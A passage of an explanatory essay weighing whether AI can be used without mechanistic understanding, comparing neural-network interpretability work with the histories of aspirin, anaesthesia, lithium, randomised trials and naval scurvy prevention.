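# Using AI without fully understanding it: comparisons with medicines, brains and ecosystems

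## The argument from other things we use without understanding

Most current AI systems run on neural networks, mathematical functions with as many as trillions of adjustable numbers, which a training program sets automatically. The engineers who build such a system cannot explain in detail how it arrives at a given answer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that researchers need to learn to interpret these systems before they become much more powerful. A common reply is that people have always relied on things they did not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium although researchers have not settled how it works. Employers trust their staff without examining their brains, and fishing fleets depend on ecosystems that biologists only partly understand. People who make this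 argument conclude that if all of that is reasonable, so is using AI without fully understanding it.

In these cases, people lack knowledge of a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) defines a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for it, a definition philosophers of science now broadly share. In the greenhouse effect, sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the warmed Earth radiates infrared, and certain gases absorb that infrared and keep the heat in. Knowing this is mechanistic knowledge, and it lets a person work out what more carbon dioxide will do. A long series of temperature readings alone is only behavioural evidence, which comes from observing or testing a thing without reference to its inner workings.

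### The argument in premises

Written out, the reply looks like this:

1. People justifiably use X without mechanistic knowledge of X.
2. AI resembles X in the relevant respects.
3. So people may justifiably use AI without mechanistic knowledge of AI.

The argument compares AI with something else people use without fully understanding it, such as a medicine, a colleague's judgement or a fishery. It has the same form as any argument from analogy. One thing, the source, resembles another, the target, and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Such arguments give their conclusions some support but never make them certain.

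The first premise is easy to accept for at least some X. Few people would say that doctors should have withheld aspirin until biochemists understood how it worked. The argument then depends mostly on whether AI resembles X in the relevant ways, and in particular on what "relevant" means.

Aspirin had a long record of use before anyone knew its mechanism. That record of what happened to people who took it made the ignorance tolerable, but the ignorance was never a reason to take the drug. An unlabelled white tablet found at the back of a drawer is also small, white and made for swallowing, and the person holding it also doesn't know how it would act in the body. Nobody should swallow it because of those similarities, since it lacks aspirin's record.

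### Which resemblances count

Counting similarities therefore does not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

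In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a way to sort the similarities, which lists the properties of the source and the target in two columns. The properties they share form the positive analogy and those in which they differ form the negative analogy, terms that John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. If nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart to some property of the source, that property belongs to the neutral analogy. Hesse then distinguished relations across the columns (a drug and a network are both opaque) from relations down a column (a good record makes it reasonable to take the drug). She required the relations down a column to be causal, so that the shared properties are relevant to the feature being inferred. She rejected an analogy once a property essential to those causal relations turned out to be part of the negative analogy. For example, physicists had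 modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. By Hesse's standard, that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow.

Hesse's conditions are somewhat too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. Which properties count as essential also varies with the conclusion being drawn. The philosopher Paul Bartha kept the core of Hesse's idea in a looser form. He requires a clear connection, in the source, between the shared properties and the feature in question. He also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical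 difference that would prevent it.

A shared property can even count against an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica and present-day Mars are both cold, but cold makes life less likely. The warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago is therefore the better candidate, although it resembles Antarctica less. Opacity has the same role in the argument about AI. Medicines and neural networks may well both be opaque, but opacity makes the use of either harder to justify.

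Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, reach a similar view of an influential version of the argument, which Alex John London made in 2019 about AI in medicine. London argues that machine learning, like our knowledge of drugs, rests on associations, owes little to theory and often leaves the mechanism unknown. Ratti and Zuchowski object that these shared properties do not imply that medicine's remedy will also work for AI. That remedy is the randomised trial, which assigns a treatment by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment. Practical experience was needed to show that trials can manage the risks of drugs, so Ratti and Zuchowski would borrow a research strategy from medicine but not a prediction about AI.

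Anyone who defends using AI by comparing it to X, something else we use without fully understanding, has to say what made using X reasonable and then show that AI has it too.

### In what sense nobody understands a neural network

In one sense people know everything about neural networks, so it sounds odd to say that nobody understands them. A network is a chain of steps, each of which multiplies incoming numbers by weights (also called parameters), adds up the results, and typically applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that a language model's weights start out random. The model receives a snippet of text and guesses the next word, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Martin Wattenberg, who studies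 language models at Harvard, compares the process to growing a tomato, where one waters and weeds, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

Unlike a tomato plant, a neural network can be inspected completely, because researchers can read every weight and repeat every calculation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that natural scientists look for mathematics to describe what they observe, while people who study networks already have the mathematics and run experiments to find out what it does.

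Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, treat understanding a system as compressing it into a description that a person can follow. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, and any small set leaves out others that matter a great deal. The code that defines and trains an image-recognition network fits in fewer than 100 lines, and people understand it, but the trained network has millions of weights that hold information from the training images. Lillicrap and Kording expect these weights to be hard to summarize because the world itself is hard to summarize. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle yields such facts.

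A very small network shows what the missing description looks like once someone finds it. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, includes one with ten weights. It reads two numbers in sequence and has to output the position of the smaller. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

ARC worked out why, and along the way built a perfect version by hand, in which every weight is +1 or −1. That version is easy to follow. Call the numbers x and y. The network has two internal units, A and B, and after it has read both numbers they hold

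A = max(0, y − x) and B = max(0, x − y).

The score for the first position is A − B and the score for the second is B − A, and the network outputs the position with the higher score. With 3 and 5, A is 2 and B is 0, so the scores are 2 and −2 and the network correctly outputs the first position. It subtracts one number from the other and uses the sign of the result to choose the position.

The trained network does nearly the same thing. For close pairs, its output depends on the sign of ax − by, where a and b should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. It therefore goes wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. From the geometry, the share of such pairs is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. ARC worked this out from the weights with a few calculations. Testing would take tens of thousands of trials to reach the same precision.

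This success did not extend far. ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights that handles three numbers, but it got stuck on one with 432 weights and 16 internal units, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC could say roughly what five of the units do (one holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest), but most of the other eleven have denser connections. Both networks are far smaller than large language models, which have billions of weights.

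### Three levels of description

The usual account of what a complete description contains comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose *Vision* (1982) uses a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level is a statement of what problem the device solves and why it solves that one. The register adds. Addition is the right operation because buying nothing should cost nothing, reordering the goods or splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition. The middle level is the procedure, which is to write the prices in decimal digits, add from the right, and carry when a sum exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical realisation, which is wires and transistors in the register and something quite different in a child who adds by the same procedure.

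ARC's ten-weight network can be explained at all three levels. The problem is to find the smaller of two numbers, the procedure is to subtract one from the other and check the sign, and the physical implementation is ten weights on a chip. For large networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that researchers know essentially everything at the bottom level but lack good explanations at the levels above. The procedure is the obvious gap, but the problem is also less clear than it looks, because "predict the next word" describes what training rewards but doesn't specify what the finished model computes when someone asks it about a rash.

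Marr also argued that the procedure matters in practice, because different procedures for the same problem tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. Two systems with the same test score can therefore perform differently on new cases, and we can't predict this from the score alone.

### Four things people call understanding

People disagree over whether anyone "understands" AI partly because they conflate four abilities: predicting what a system will do, controlling it, explaining it, and knowing where it will fail. People often have some of these abilities without the others.

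A system's past performance can be enough to predict how well it will perform. Anyone who runs the 432-weight network on enough random sequences will find that it is right about 95% of the time, and can expect the same on more sequences of the same sort without understanding what its units do.

People can sometimes control a system, in the sense of changing its behaviour in a chosen direction, before they can explain it. Researchers can change a language model's output by editing its weights or the signals inside it. But Quanta Magazine reports that even when they have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, they can sometimes change the model's information about that concept by editing somewhere else. In other experiments, they switched off one part of a model and found that other parts took over its function.

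An explanation can be real and still leave a lot out. ARC learned enough from the five units to design a new 22-unit network by hand with 99% accuracy, but could not estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as well as plain sampling does.

For someone deciding whether to use a system, knowing where it will fail is probably the most valuable of the four. If a laboratory used the ten-weight network only to compare measurements that agree to five digits, the network would be wrong about half the time. Its weights would be the same, and the figure of 1 in 13,000 would still be correct for random pairs. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on.

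Ratti and Zuchowski repeat a more realistic example, in which a system is trained early in the pandemic to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. When the virus mutates and the typical symptoms change, the system becomes less accurate. Its users can predict this only if they know that it relies on those symptoms, or if they can connect its workings to what they know about the disease. A similar problem arises when an image classifier learns a shortcut, relying on a non-medical feature that happened to accompany the diagnosis in its training images. People usually discover the shortcut when the errors begin.

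### Opaque to whom, and for how long

The standard philosophical term for this kind of ignorance is epistemic opacity, which comes from Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result. It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature they are. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which have too many steps, carried out too fast, for anybody to check.

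A process is opaque in this sense to particular people, as San Pedro emphasises in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. Opacity comes in degrees and can shrink as people learn. The ten-weight network was opaque to ARC before the analysis and is still opaque to anyone who has not read it. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds to the definition a requirement that the person responsible for a decision be able to survey the steps in time. An explanation that takes a specialist six months to produce may be excellent science but still come too late to help a doctor treat a patient.

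Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make a related distinction between opacity in practice and opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when people could understand it but lack the skill, or when it has too many connections for anyone to go through. It is opaque in principle when no human, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. They think that large machine-learning systems are opaque in both ways, partly because training sets some of the program without human oversight. That reason seems too weak, because training set the ten weights of ARC's network in the same way and ARC explained them afterwards.

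Whether anyone can do the same for a network a billion times larger is an open question. Lillicrap and Kording allowed that someone might one day manage it or prove it impossible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a conjecture that humans can understand the procedures inside networks, and they regard the project of finding mechanisms in networks as intractable without it. Understanding a network would not require following every step. Marr pointed out that physicists describe a bottle of gas by temperature and pressure and ignore the individual particles. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be described so simply, because gas atoms are interchangeable and brain cells may each be unique. Much of their reasoning applies to trained networks too.

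Whether a system is opaque in practice or in principle affects what the comparison with medicines can support. Aspirin was opaque in practice, and biochemists eventually explained how it works. People who use large networks now can hope for a similar explanation if the networks are opaque only in practice, but if they are opaque in principle, users will always have to rely on behavioural evidence.

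### What to ask of each comparison

The comparisons with medicines, people and ecosystems should each be examined with the same three questions. The first is what people relied on instead of mechanistic knowledge. It might have been trials, long experience, a colleague's track record, or a mechanism that everybody believed in and that was wrong. The second is which task, people, setting and stakes this evidence covered. These are the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under one set of them may not hold under another. The third is what happened when people went outside those conditions.

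For the 432-weight network, sampling took the place of an explanation. The samples were sequences of ten numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, so somebody would have to test the network again for any other kind of sequence.

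## Aspirin, lithium and anaesthesia: medicines used before anyone knew how they work

Aspirin, general anaesthetics and lithium are the usual examples of medicines that were useful before anyone understood how they worked. Researchers have since explained aspirin almost completely, anaesthesia in part and lithium hardly at all. Doctors also relied on different things for each drug in the meantime.

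### Aspirin

People have treated pain with willow extracts for more than 3,000 years, and an Egyptian papyrus of 1534 BCE mentions them, according to *Controversies and Clarifications Regarding the Role of Aspirin in Preeclampsia Prevention*. The useful ingredients are salicylates. In 1897 Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, attached a small chemical group called an acetyl group to salicylic acid, and Bayer named the product aspirin. *Metabolic-Hydroxy and Carboxy Functionalization of Alkyl Moieties in Drug Molecules* explains that chemists suspected one exposed part of salicylic acid irritated the stomach, and the acetyl group covered that part. They were mistaken, and aspirin irritates the stomach for a different reason, but the acetyl group turned out to be central to how the drug works.

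For the next 74 years doctors knew what aspirin did and at what doses, but little about how it worked. Pharmacologists could tell it apart from morphine, which was a stronger painkiller, and from steroids, which reduced inflammation differently (Vane and Botting, 2003). In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane found that aspirin inhibits an enzyme now called cyclooxygenase, or COX. The body uses this enzyme to make prostaglandins, including those that cause inflammation, pain and fever. According to DrugBank, an online database of medicines, other prostaglandins protect the stomach lining, so Vane's discovery also explained aspirin's stomach trouble.

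Later work showed how aspirin disables the enzyme. In the 1970s researchers gave aspirin a radioactive acetyl group and traced it in platelets, the cell fragments that form blood clots. According to *Beyond COX-1*, the group attached mainly to three proteins, but at realistic doses only one of them stopped taking up more as the dose rose. That suggested a specific site, and the protein proved to be COX-1, one form of the enzyme. *Effects of Aspirin on Endothelial Function and Hypertension* reports that the acetyl group attaches to a single amino acid, at position 529 in the chain. In 1995 Patrick Loll, Daniel Picot and Michael Garavito published the crystal structure of the enzyme after treating it with a close relative of aspirin. The enzyme's raw material has to pass through a long, narrow tunnel, which the attached group obstructs.

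Vane's discovery has the better claim to be the explanation of how aspirin works, because it answers the question a doctor would ask: why one drug relieves pain, lowers fever and upsets the stomach. The 1995 structure answers a narrower question, which arises only for someone who already accepts Vane's answer. The common statement that doctors prescribed aspirin for a century without knowing how it works therefore overstates the period by about 25 years. Not everyone accepted Vane's answer immediately. In *The mode of action of aspirin-like drugs*, Vane (1978) was still replying to a critic, while describing his theory as "monumentally secure". He shared a Nobel Prize in 1982 for the work on prostaglandins.

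The deeper findings matter for some uses of the drug. Platelets have no nucleus, and the acetyl group never comes off, so aspirin disables a platelet's COX-1 for the rest of its ten-day life. This helps to explain why a small daily dose can prevent clots. Knowing only that aspirin reduces prostaglandins would not explain it. For other uses the mechanism is still unsettled. Aspirin may slow some bowel cancers, and *Aspirin sensitivity of PIK3CA-mutated Colorectal Cancer* describes an experiment in which aspirin attached acetyl groups to 523 different proteins in cancer cells. One of these proteins, which helps to control growth, became less active, but nobody has yet verified that the acetyl group was the cause.

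### General anaesthesia

On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and a surgeon operated on the man's neck while he lay quiet. Within months surgeons in Europe were using ether. They knew that the vapour made people unconscious and that too much could kill them, but they did not know what it did in the brain.

Ether's effect was obvious without a controlled trial, because patients had previously screamed and struggled through operations. Anaesthetists watched the patient's breathing, pulse and pupils throughout, and could lighten the anaesthetic by letting the patient breathe fresh air. This was not always quick enough. In January 1848 a fifteen-year-old English girl, Hannah Greener, died within minutes of inhaling chloroform to have a toenail removed.

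The first real clue to a mechanism came around 1900, when Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently noticed that substances that dissolve well in olive oil are strong anaesthetics. Modern figures show how well the rule works. Anaesthetists measure the strength of a gas by the concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. Multiplying that concentration, in atmospheres, by the gas's solubility in oil gives a roughly constant number:

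- nitrous oxide: 1.04 × 1.4 ≈ 1.5
- halothane: 0.0075 × 224 ≈ 1.7

Halothane is about 140 times as strong as nitrous oxide, yet the two products are nearly the same.

For decades most researchers concluded that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells, because those that dissolve better in oil tend to be more potent. But a protein with a greasy pocket would also attract molecules that dissolve in oil. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that many anaesthetics inhibit a firefly protein in a test tube with no fat present, at concentrations close to those that anaesthetise animals. The injected anaesthetic etomidate is further evidence that anaesthetics act on proteins. Its two mirror-image forms dissolve equally well in fat, but one is much more potent.

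Researchers then turned to particular proteins, especially the GABA-A receptor, which quietens nerve cells. In 2003 Rachel Jurd and colleagues bred mice with a single altered amino acid in one version of this receptor. The injected anaesthetics propofol and etomidate no longer stopped these mice from moving in response to pain, but inhaled anaesthetics still worked almost normally. Ketamine acts mainly on a different receptor. So anaesthetics probably have no single target in common, and membranes may still be involved. In 2020 Mahmud Arif Pavel and colleagues reported that inhaled anaesthetics disrupt fatty clusters in the membrane, which causes a potassium channel to open.

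Some recent work looks for changes in brain activity that different anaesthetics share. In *Convergent effects of different anesthetics on changes in phase alignment of cortical oscillations*, Alexandra Bardon and colleagues (2025) recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys under ketamine and dexmedetomidine, two drugs with different molecular targets. With both drugs, rhythms in different regions of the same hemisphere moved out of step, while rhythms in matching regions of the two hemispheres came more into step. These changes might be how both drugs cause unresponsiveness, or they might only accompany it. Researchers can name many of the proteins that anaesthetics act on, but they still disagree about which of the later effects removes consciousness.

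### Lithium

Lithium came into psychiatry through a series of errors, which *The Rise of a Legend* (Fountoulakis, 2025) traces back to the nineteenth century. Physicians at the time blamed uric acid for gout and many other illnesses, including mania. Lithium forms a soluble salt with uric acid, so they prescribed it to wash the acid out. The theory was wrong, and a dose large enough to dissolve uric acid deposits in the body would have been poisonous.

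John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, suspected that people with mania produced too much of some toxic substance, so he injected their urine into guinea pigs to look for it. For a later experiment he needed uric acid in a soluble form, so he used lithium urate. He noticed that lithium made the animals lethargic, probably by poisoning them. In February 1948 he took lithium himself for two weeks, and then gave it to ten patients with mania.

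Cade's 1949 paper reported dramatic improvement, but he had no control group. *British contributions to the therapeutic use of John Cade's lithium* counts two of the ten responses as only partial and temporary. His first patient, WB, who had been ill for 30 years, recovered on lithium, relapsed after he stopped taking it, and recovered again when he restarted. This sequence is better evidence that lithium helped him than a single recovery would have been. But in May 1950 WB died of lithium poisoning, and Cade gave up the treatment. *Lithium orotate* recounts that in the United States, meanwhile, several people had died after using lithium chloride as a substitute for table salt, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned such products.

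Lithium became usable when doctors learned to measure its level in patients' blood, and they did not need to know what it did in the brain. In Melbourne, Edward Trautner and Charles Noack treated 100 patients and measured their blood lithium with a new instrument, the flame spectrophotometer. They reduced or paused the dose when signs of poisoning appeared, and none of the patients died. In this and later studies, Trautner's group worked out a range of blood levels that was safe and effective.

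Better evidence that lithium helped took longer. In Denmark, Mogens Schou published an early controlled trial in 1954. He assigned manic patients to lithium or placebo by coin flip and alternated the two every two weeks. By 1959 he had found 15 published reports covering 370 patients, 82% of whom had improved, but only his own study had a control group. In 1967 Schou and Poul Baastrup reported that patients who used to relapse every 8 months did so only every 60 to 85 months on lithium.

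Two London psychiatrists, Aubrey Lewis and Michael Shepherd, were unconvinced, and Lewis called the treatment "dangerous nonsense". Fountoulakis thinks the critics were probably right about the methods, though wrong about the drug. People tend to start a treatment after a bad spell, when an illness that comes in episodes often improves anyway. In 1970 Baastrup, Schou and colleagues answered with a double-blind trial that switched some patients already taking lithium to placebo. This tested the effect of stopping lithium, which could differ from the effect of never having started. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970 and for preventing relapses in 1974.

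How lithium works is still disputed. One hypothesis is based on the 1980 discovery that lithium inhibits an enzyme that recycles inositol, which cells need to pass on signals. Overactive nerve cells would run short of inositol first, so lithium would calm them and mostly leave the others alone. However, Belmaker (2025) notes in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* that ebselen, which also inhibits the enzyme and lowers inositol in the brain, failed to reproduce lithium's effects in key animal tests. A second hypothesis is that lithium works by inhibiting GSK-3, an enzyme involved in many cell processes. Two teams discovered this inhibition in 1996, but it occurs only at or above the top of the range of doses used in treatment, so it may have more to do with lithium's toxicity than with its benefit.

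Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, are more hopeful about these hypotheses. They report that many recent studies point to the same two enzymes, although a genetic study of 40,000 people with bipolar disorder found no link to common variants of the main GSK-3 gene. In 2026, *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* still listed GSK-3 inhibition among lithium's key mechanisms. Belmaker suspects that part of this history reflects fashion, because in each period researchers found that lithium affected whichever system they were studying, from noradrenaline in the 1960s to gene expression around 2000. Because the mechanism is unknown, no laboratory test predicts which patients will respond to lithium, and chemists have no rational way to design an improved version.

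### How a trial shows that a drug works without showing how

A doctor who gives a drug and sees the patient recover does not know what would have happened without it. A randomised trial estimates this from other patients who were randomly assigned not to get the drug.

Suppose researchers recruit 200 people with the same illness and randomly assign 100 to a drug and 100 to a placebo. The assignment does not depend on how ill people are, how old they are, which genes they carry or any undiscovered causes of recovery. These factors therefore tend to balance out between the two groups, and any remaining imbalance is random, so statisticians can calculate how large it is likely to be. If doctors chose who got the drug, they might favour patients who were likely to recover anyway.

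The arms also have to stay comparable after assignment. Neither patients nor doctors should know who is taking the drug, since hope and extra attention can affect how people feel and how others rate them. In the main analysis, researchers count each person in the arm they were randomly assigned to, even if they stopped taking their tablets. If researchers left out people who quit because of side effects, the remaining patients in the drug arm would no longer be a random group.

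At the end, 60 of the 100 patients on the drug have improved and 40 of the 100 on placebo. If the researchers ran the trial properly, the difference of 20 percentage points comes from the drug, from luck in the assignment, or from some of both. The standard error measures how much luck typically contributes:

√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) = √0.0048 ≈ 0.069, or about 7 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points here, either side of the result, so it runs from about 6 to 34 points. If researchers repeated such trials many times and calculated an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Zero is well outside this interval, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the result. We can conclude that the drug caused some of the improvement without knowing how it works.

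The interval is still wide. If the true difference is 6 points, doctors have to treat about 17 people for one extra person to improve, and if it is 34 points, about three. A smaller difference would have been harder to interpret. In the BALANCE trial, 41% of patients on lithium and 31% on valproate, an epilepsy drug, stayed free of new episodes, a difference Belmaker calls barely statistically significant. With 100 patients in each group, the simple calculation above would give an interval from about −3 to 23 points, which includes zero.

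The result is also an average. About 40 of the patients on the drug would probably have improved on placebo, and the trial cannot show which 20 or so improved because of the drug. Nor does it establish that the drug works in people the researchers excluded, who might include children, pregnant women or people with failing kidneys. A harm that affects one person in a thousand would most likely not appear among 100 patients. An eight-week trial also cannot reveal damage that takes years to develop, such as the kidney problems that doctors worry about in patients on long-term lithium.

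### Testing before and after approval

Such a trial is one stage in a longer process. Companies first test a new drug on cells and animals. In phase 1 they give it to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, to find out which doses people tolerate and how quickly the body removes the drug. In phase 2 they look for a useful dose and early signs of benefit in patients, and in phase 3 they usually test the drug on hundreds or thousands of patients. An approved drug comes with instructions that state the dose and the contraindications, which are conditions that make the drug unsafe for a particular patient. After approval, companies must report serious suspected side effects to regulators, who can add warnings or withdraw the drug.

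Since 1962, when Congress acted after the thalidomide disaster, American law has required proof that a drug works. A company must supply "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies. The FDA has usually taken this to mean at least two trials, though since 1997 the law has also allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. Belmaker points out that the company does not have to show that its drug is better than the best existing one.

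Neither American nor European law requires a drug's mechanism to be known before approval. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* cites the diabetes drug metformin as an approved medicine whose workings are still unclear. FDA rules require the company to say so on the label if a drug's mechanism is unknown. The European Union's 2001 medicines directive requires regulators to refuse a drug if the applicant has not adequately substantiated its efficacy or if its risks outweigh its benefits. It calls for the mode of action only "if possible", and states that showing a biological effect in people is not enough to establish a benefit to patients.

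Beliefs about how a drug works can still affect how much evidence regulators ask for. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The manufacturer had stopped both of its large trials early because they seemed unlikely to succeed, and later analyses of the data were inconsistent (Lau and Seifert, 2025, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*). The FDA accepted the fall in amyloid as a stand-in for benefit, on condition that the company ran another trial to confirm that patients benefited. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) refused to approve the drug, partly because it saw too little evidence that removing amyloid helps patients. So a plausible mechanism can sometimes get a drug approved on weaker clinical evidence, while a drug with no known mechanism has to rely on its trials.

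### How many approved drugs have no known mechanism

The number of drugs that remain unexplained depends on what counts as knowing how a drug works. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) cited two widely quoted figures, that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target (the molecule, usually a protein, that a drug acts on) and that up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. They used software to compare each unexplained drug with compounds whose targets were known, and then searched the literature. Most of the missing targets were already in published papers but not in the databases. Only 13 FDA-approved drugs, about 1% of the total, still had no plausible target.

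Pharmacologists generally believed that benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, acted on histamine and muscarinic receptors. When Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues tested it, they found that it had almost no effect on either, but that it did bind to dopamine receptors, which are an accepted target for anti-nausea drugs.

Newer drugs are more likely to have an unknown target or mechanism, perhaps because researchers have had less time to study them. *Network Analysis of Drug–target Interactions* counts 61 drugs (17%) without a known target among 361 that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2015. Lau and Seifert classify the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023 (8%), and for 12 of the 424 that the EMA approved (3%). They suggest that the FDA is more willing than the EMA to accept drugs that nobody fully understands. But only the FDA approved 32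 of the 49, and companies often apply in the United States first or do not apply in Europe, so the gap may have little to do with the EMA's standards.

All of these counts probably understate how often we don't know how a drug treats a disease, which is what matters to a doctor. Lithium, for example, has two well-documented targets, but researchers still do not agree on how it treats bipolar disorder. Nearly all approved drugs have a plausible target, but the mechanism is unclear for perhaps one in twelve recent American approvals.

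### What doctors know about a drug they cannot explain

Even with lithium, only one part of a well-studied process is not understood. Chemists know exactly what is in the tablet, and every dose contains the same ion. The body does not break lithium down, and the kidneys remove nearly all of it. Doctors can measure its level in the blood and know roughly which levels help and which are dangerous. They also know to check mainly the kidneys, thyroid and parathyroid glands during long treatment.

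Patients also have much of their biology in common. Their kidneys work in much the same way, which is one reason the blood lithium levels measured by Trautner's group in Melbourne were useful to Schou in Aarhus. Where patients differ, doctors often know which differences matter. Someone with weak kidneys retains more lithium and needs a lower dose or a different drug, and dehydration can raise anyone's lithium level.

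This knowledge lets doctors anticipate some dangers even if no lithium trial has tested for them. Ibuprofen inhibits the same enzyme as aspirin and so reduces the prostaglandins that help regulate blood flow through the kidneys. The kidneys then remove less lithium, and its level in the blood can rise. A doctor who knows this can choose another painkiller or check the patient's blood more often, even without knowing how lithium steadies mood.

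## Scurvy, heart drugs and thalidomide: what missing and mistaken mechanisms cost

Doctors could not explain how lithium worked, but they could measure it in a patient's blood. The Royal Navy could not measure the substance in lemon juice that prevented scurvy, and in the nineteenth century it switched to a different juice without noticing that it was much weaker. In the 1980s heart specialists had a clear idea of how two drugs would save lives, but the drugs killed patients. Thalidomide, a sedative, injured thousands of children before birth, and tests on mice and rats did not reveal the danger.

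### Scurvy

Scurvy makes the gums swell, loosens the teeth and eventually kills. It comes from a lack of vitamin C, which people have to get from food. *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* (Hemilä, 2022) cites an estimate that scurvy killed more than two million sailors in the age of sail.

In May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS Salisbury, took twelve sailors with scurvy, kept them in the same quarters on the same basic diet, and gave each pair a different treatment. Lind's *Of the prevention of the scurvy* lists the treatments as cider, vinegar, sea water, elixir of vitriol (a preparation of sulphuric acid), a paste that included garlic and mustard seed, and two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the men eating it was fit for duty, and the other soon recovered enough to nurse the rest. The cider drinkers improved a little over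 the fortnight and the others hardly at all. Two men per treatment is very few, and Lind gave the sea water to two of the worst cases, but the fruit worked so fast that the result was still good evidence.

Lind thought that the main cause of scurvy was moist air, and he argued against a physician who blamed a diet without fresh vegetables. To preserve citrus juice for long voyages, he recommended concentrating it in nearly boiling water for several hours. Heat destroys much of the vitamin C, and according to the James Lind Library, later observers could not detect any benefit from the concentrate. James Cook kept his crews almost free of scurvy, but he used fresh food and many other measures at once, so nobody could tell which had worked, and he recommended malt.

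In 1793 a fleet carrying lemon juice reached Madras without scurvy after nineteen weeks at sea, and two years later the Admiralty approved the juice for general issue. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 sailors with scurvy in 1780 and two in total from 1806 to 1810, according to Maciej Cegłowski's blog, Idle Words (2010).

In 1860 the navy began to replace Mediterranean lemons with limes from British plantations in the West Indies. People used "lemon" and "lime" loosely, and many believed that lemon juice worked because it was acidic. Limes are more acidic, so they seemed likely to work better. Lind's test was evidence against the belief that acid cured scurvy, because four of his twelve patients had taken vinegar or sulphuric acid and their scurvy had not improved.

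The limes were in fact much worse at preventing scurvy. Harriette Chick and colleagues tested both juices on animals in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) and found that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as lemon juice. One monkey developed severe scurvy on a small daily ration of fresh lime juice and recovered on the same amount of lemon juice. The preserved lime juice that sailors drank was useless.

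For years nobody noticed, because scurvy takes four to eight months to appear on a poor diet and steamships had made most voyages shorter than that. In 1875 George Nares led an expedition to the Arctic, and many of his men got scurvy at the end of the first winter, including some who had stayed on the ship and taken their lime juice every day. Chick and colleagues compared this with the voyage of the Investigator, which went to the Arctic in 1850 with lemon juice. Its crew stayed remarkably free of scurvy for two years.

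Doctors at the time drew a different conclusion. On an Arctic expedition in the 1890s, the men who ate fresh bear meat stayed well, while those who preferred salted meat developed scurvy despite compulsory lime juice, and two died. The expedition's doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, concluded that scurvy was a slow poisoning by ptomaines, substances that bacteria supposedly produced in decaying meat. The expedition's leader, Frederick Jackson, then ran an experiment with Vaughan Harley in which monkeys that ate stale tinned meat developed scurvy and monkeys that ate meat from freshly opened tins did not. A medical editorial, *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), said this strongly supported the theory and asked whether lime juice was "a mere fetich".

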